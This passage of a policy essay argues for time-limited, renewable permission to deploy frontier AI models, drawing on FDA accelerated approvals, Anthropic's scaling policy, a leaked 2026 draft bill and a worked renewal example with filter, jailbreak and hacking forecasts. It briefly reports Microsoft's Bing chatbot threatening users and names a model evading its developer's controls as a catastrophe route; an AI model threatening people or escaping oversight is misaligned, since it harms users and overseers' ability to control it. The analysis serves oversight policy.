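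Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, shows how this can go wrong. The FDA approved it in February 2011 based on a trial of 463 women. About 37% of those who received the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those who received a placebo. The date of birth was a surrogate for the benefit that mattered, the baby's health. A confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women, reported in March 2019, showed no improvement in either.

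The FDA's advisers voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal that autumn, and its drug centre proposed withdrawal a year later. The manufacturer contested the proposal, partly by arguing that the second trial had enrolled women at lower risk. After a hearing in 2022, the advisers voted 14 to 1 against the drug, and the FDA withdrew approval in April 2023. The evidence had arrived eight years after Makena went on sale, and withdrawal took another four. The manufacturer could keep selling the drug throughout, so it gained from every delay.

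Makena was an extreme case but not an isolated one. In 2022 the health department's inspector general found that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals had unfinished confirmatory trials, 35 of them past their original deadline. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) followed 46 cancer approvals for more than five years and found that confirmatory trials had shown a clinical benefit for 20. Congress tightened the rules in December 2022, so the FDA can now require that the confirmatory trial be under way before it approves a drug, and it has a faster procedure for withdrawing approval.

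The FDA can also narrow an approval. In 2005, after the lung cancer drug Iressa failed a confirmatory trial, the agency restricted it mostly to patients who were already benefiting. A complete withdrawal would have taken the drug from them. Researchers later found that it helps people whose tumours have a particular mutation, and the FDA approved it for them in 2015.

For AI, the surrogates would be test scores and incident counts, but no confirmatory trial could test the claim that catastrophe is very unlikely. An AI regulator would therefore have to keep relying on surrogates each time it renewed permission. This gives it more reason than the FDA to make permission expire automatically, so that delay hurts the developer.

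### Anthropic's own review cycle

The closest thing to a renewal system at a leading AI company is Anthropic's scaling policy, which is voluntary. The policy requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months, and to publish an analysis within 30 days if it decides between reports that an internal model poses significant extra risk. Each report must cover safeguards that changed or lapsed, goals the company missed, and decisions to use risky models internally since the last report, including whether those decisions still look reasonable.

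The backward look is valuable because it makes the company compare its earlier description of its safeguards with what it did. But no permission expires under the policy, and no model has to come off the market if a rating rises or a report is late. The executives who approve the reports also decide what to do. Anthropic promises to delay development only of models that could dramatically accelerate research, and only if it has a clear lead over its competitors or all of its relevant competitors can already make strong safety arguments. An outside firm checks about once a year whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

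Anthropic also decides what happens after a bad result, so GovAI's complaint that the reports rest largely on self-reporting applies to the consequences as well as the evidence. Anthropic recommends a stricter arrangement for the industry, in which third parties would ideally decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate.

### The leaked bill and Amodei's November proposals

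In October 2026 *Politico* published a confidential draft of a federal law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), the draft would let the government seek to block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Outside evaluators would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing an assessment, however long the assessment took.

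The word "imminent" is a poor fit for small probabilities. Suppose government experts think a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a million deaths this year. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths, 20 times the bill's figure. But the chance in any one month is about 1 in 12,000, and a judge might well decide that this isn't imminent. Under that ruling, the government could not act on the kind of risk that worries Anthropic most until it was nearly too late.

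Critics also objected to the bill's provisions. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to make its case in a federal court. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting. Evaluators could certify themselves and take payment from the developers they assessed. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress, and arguably made it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today.

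Anthropic promised to rewrite the part of its draft bill about state laws. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal lobbying, said the draft did not include everything the company wanted, partly because some of its ideas were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for, so a weak draft was a bad sign about what it would accept. The draft was also narrower than Anthropic's published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which says the government should be able to block models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", in a sentence that does not mention imminence.

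Six weeks after the leak, Anthropic's chief executive proposed something much closer to renewable permission. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for a law to slow AI development, though he rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, outside evaluators would work inside the companies, and the government could block training as well as release. Amodei also wants a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a significantly more capable model can help build the next one.

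| Scheme | When someone checks | What can stop a model | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy, February 2026 | Every three to six months, with extra notices in between | The company's judgment | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Leaked draft bill, October 2026 | At periodic outside assessments | A foreseeable, imminent risk above the bill's threshold | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
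| Amodei's principles, November 2026 | At the start of training or internal use | Capabilities that have outgrown safety and security | A qualified agency, through a defined process |

The technology commentator Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* that the power to block training, combined with capability thresholds, is close to a licence to train. If an agency judged the safeguards inadequate for a model's abilities, it could stop the model without showing that any harm was imminent.

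A waiting period is a weaker tool than a condition because it ends whether or not anyone has learned anything. Its value depends on what evaluators can finish in that time. METR's latest review of Anthropic's research risk appeared 113 days after the date it assessed, so even a 90-day wait would have ended first. Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days instead of the recommended 60 to 90. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to commercial pressure on AI companies. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called the wait an experiment that may be extended. Anthropic did attach a condition when it postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January. It will wait longer if its progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory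 by then, but Anthropic itself will judge that progress.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote his argument that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, while makers of small custom models cannot. Amodei responds that the rules should apply only to companies at or near the frontier. This would spare small firms most of the cost, but it would leave out smaller downloadable models, which safety advocates also consider risky. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks prefers product liability to an approval system. But a developer that caused a catastrophe would probably be unable to pay the damages.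 Amodei wants both liability and an approval system, and would not let compliance with the rules protect a company from lawsuits.

Congress had passed none of this by early December. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes another draft, from Senate negotiators, that would create a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

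### Who has to prove what

Evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe will usually be inconclusive, so the effect of all these schemes depends on who has the burden of proof. When the evidence is inconclusive, the model stays in use if the government must prove it dangerous, but not if the developer must prove it safe.

Officials have often favoured the first rule. In 2024 Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill, partly because there was little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and called for an approach based on empirical evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that such a standard can prevent the evidence from ever appearing. Developers hold most of the relevant information and publish what suits them. For example,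 when Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause.

Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence with the arguments that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used to delay regulation. The comparison shows that such calls can be a delaying tactic, but not that they always are. The examples all involve dangers that turned out to be real, and a list of feared technologies that proved harmless would instead support asking for more evidence.

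The strongest part of their case is the distinction between substantive and process rules. Substantive rules, such as a ban on releasing a certain model, limit what developers may do. Process rules govern how they do it, for instance by making them run tests, keep records and report incidents. When the risks are unknown, requiring tests makes sense, but a permanent ban is hard to justify. Many people who want strong evidence before "highly committal" policies could therefore accept process rules.

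Opponents of precaution reply that if nobody can prove a model safe, a duty to prove it amounts to a ban. They are right if the duty is taken literally. Supporting a claimed risk of 1 in 10,000 a year with an event-free record alone would take about 30,000 system-years. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected more broadly that strict precaution forbids every option, because refusing a technology also has risks, such as delaying a model that might have helped to find a medicine.

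The New Mexico plant shows that a regulator can put the burden on the operator without demanding proof that no one could give. The EPA required a reasonable expectation, defined the calculation needed to support it, and kept the right to change its decision. How much confidence a regulator should demand depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. If renewing permission for a dangerous model would do 99 times as much harm as refusing a safe one, the regulator should renew only when it is more than 99% confident that the model is safe. If the ratio is 4 to 1, the threshold is 80%.

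The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, think estimates of the probability of disaster from very advanced AI are meaningless, because there are no past data to calibrate them. If they are right, a developer's estimate of "very low" is no better founded than a critic's estimate of 10%. A regulator who accepted their view could still base renewal on facts that can be checked sooner, such as whether the safeguards ran.

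### One claim through two renewals

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer claims its model has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The regulator permits general use for six months and announces its risk limits in advance. It will allow general use if the estimated risk is no more than 1 in 10,000 per year, allow restricted use if the risk is above that but no more than 1 in 2,000, and suspend the model if the risk is any higher.

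The developer files three forecasts for the six months:

- There is a 95% chance that its filters will run on at least 99% of traffic every week.
- There is a 90% chance that every universal jailbreak that hired attackers find will be fixed within a week.
- There is an 80% chance that the model will not pass a named test of unaided hacking, even with new tools.

It also files the annual risk it would claim after each result. If the forecasts are independent, the possible results are as follows.

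| Result | Chance, on the developer's forecasts | Annual risk the developer would then claim |
|---|---|---|
| All three forecasts hold | 68% | 1 in 40,000 |
| Only the hacking forecast fails | 17% | 1 in 5,000 |
| Only the jailbreak forecast fails | 8% | 1 in 5,000 |
| Only the filter forecast fails | 4% | 1 in 2,500 |
| Two or more fail | 3% | 1 in 1,700 |

Weighting each risk by its chance gives about 1 in 10,000, so the estimates are consistent with the original claim.

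In the fourth month, the model passes the hacking test after the developer gives it better tools. The other two forecasts hold. According to the developer's own filing, the risk is now 1 in 5,000, which is too high for general use. Even a perfectly calibrated developer would miss at least one of these three forecasts 32% of the time, so one miss doesn't show that the developer is careless. A rule that withdrew permission after any miss would punish good forecasters in about a third of terms.

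The regulator has four main options at this first renewal. It could renew for general use, but only if the developer gave a convincing reason why its filed estimate of 1 in 5,000 was too high. It could restrict the model's hacking tools to vetted security firms. It could suspend the model until the developer had built better safeguards. Or it could refuse renewal, though refusal would be hard to justify under the published limits.

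The regulator chooses the restriction and shortens the next term to three months. The failed forecast raised the estimated annual risk from 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 5,000, an increase of 0.000175. If the restriction removes three-quarters of that increase, the risk falls to about 1 in 15,000. The three-quarters figure is the developer's judgment, so the regulator has an outside evaluator test whether unvetted users can still reach the tools.

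For the second term the developer files three new forecasts with the same probabilities as before, though the third now concerns a harder hacking test. This time all three hold. The regulator also has estimates from a critic, who puts the annual risk at 1 in 1,000 and in both terms gave the three forecasts chances of 90%, 70% and 40%. The first term's results favour the critic by 2.2 to 1, and the second term's favour the developer by 2.7 to 1. Together they favour the developer by only 1.2 to 1, so the regulator has learned almost nothing about whose estimate of the risk of catastrophe is right.

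The regulator has learned that the filters ran, that the developer repaired jailbreaks quickly, and that the model can hack unaided. The model still has that ability, so a good second term is no reason to lift the restriction. The regulator renews the restricted permission for six months and states what would restore general use, such as an outside trial in which skilled attackers fail to get past the filters to the hacking ability. If the developer had failed to report a result, the regulator would have counted that result as a miss, as banking supervisors do.

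The developer can weaken this system by filing risk estimates that barely change if a forecast fails. For example, it might say that failing the hacking test would raise the risk only from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 9,900. The regulator can ask the critic and an independent panel for the same conditional estimates, and use the highest one unless the developer shows why it is wrong. The regulator can also reject any forecast whose failure would leave the permission unchanged, and choose a replacement itself.
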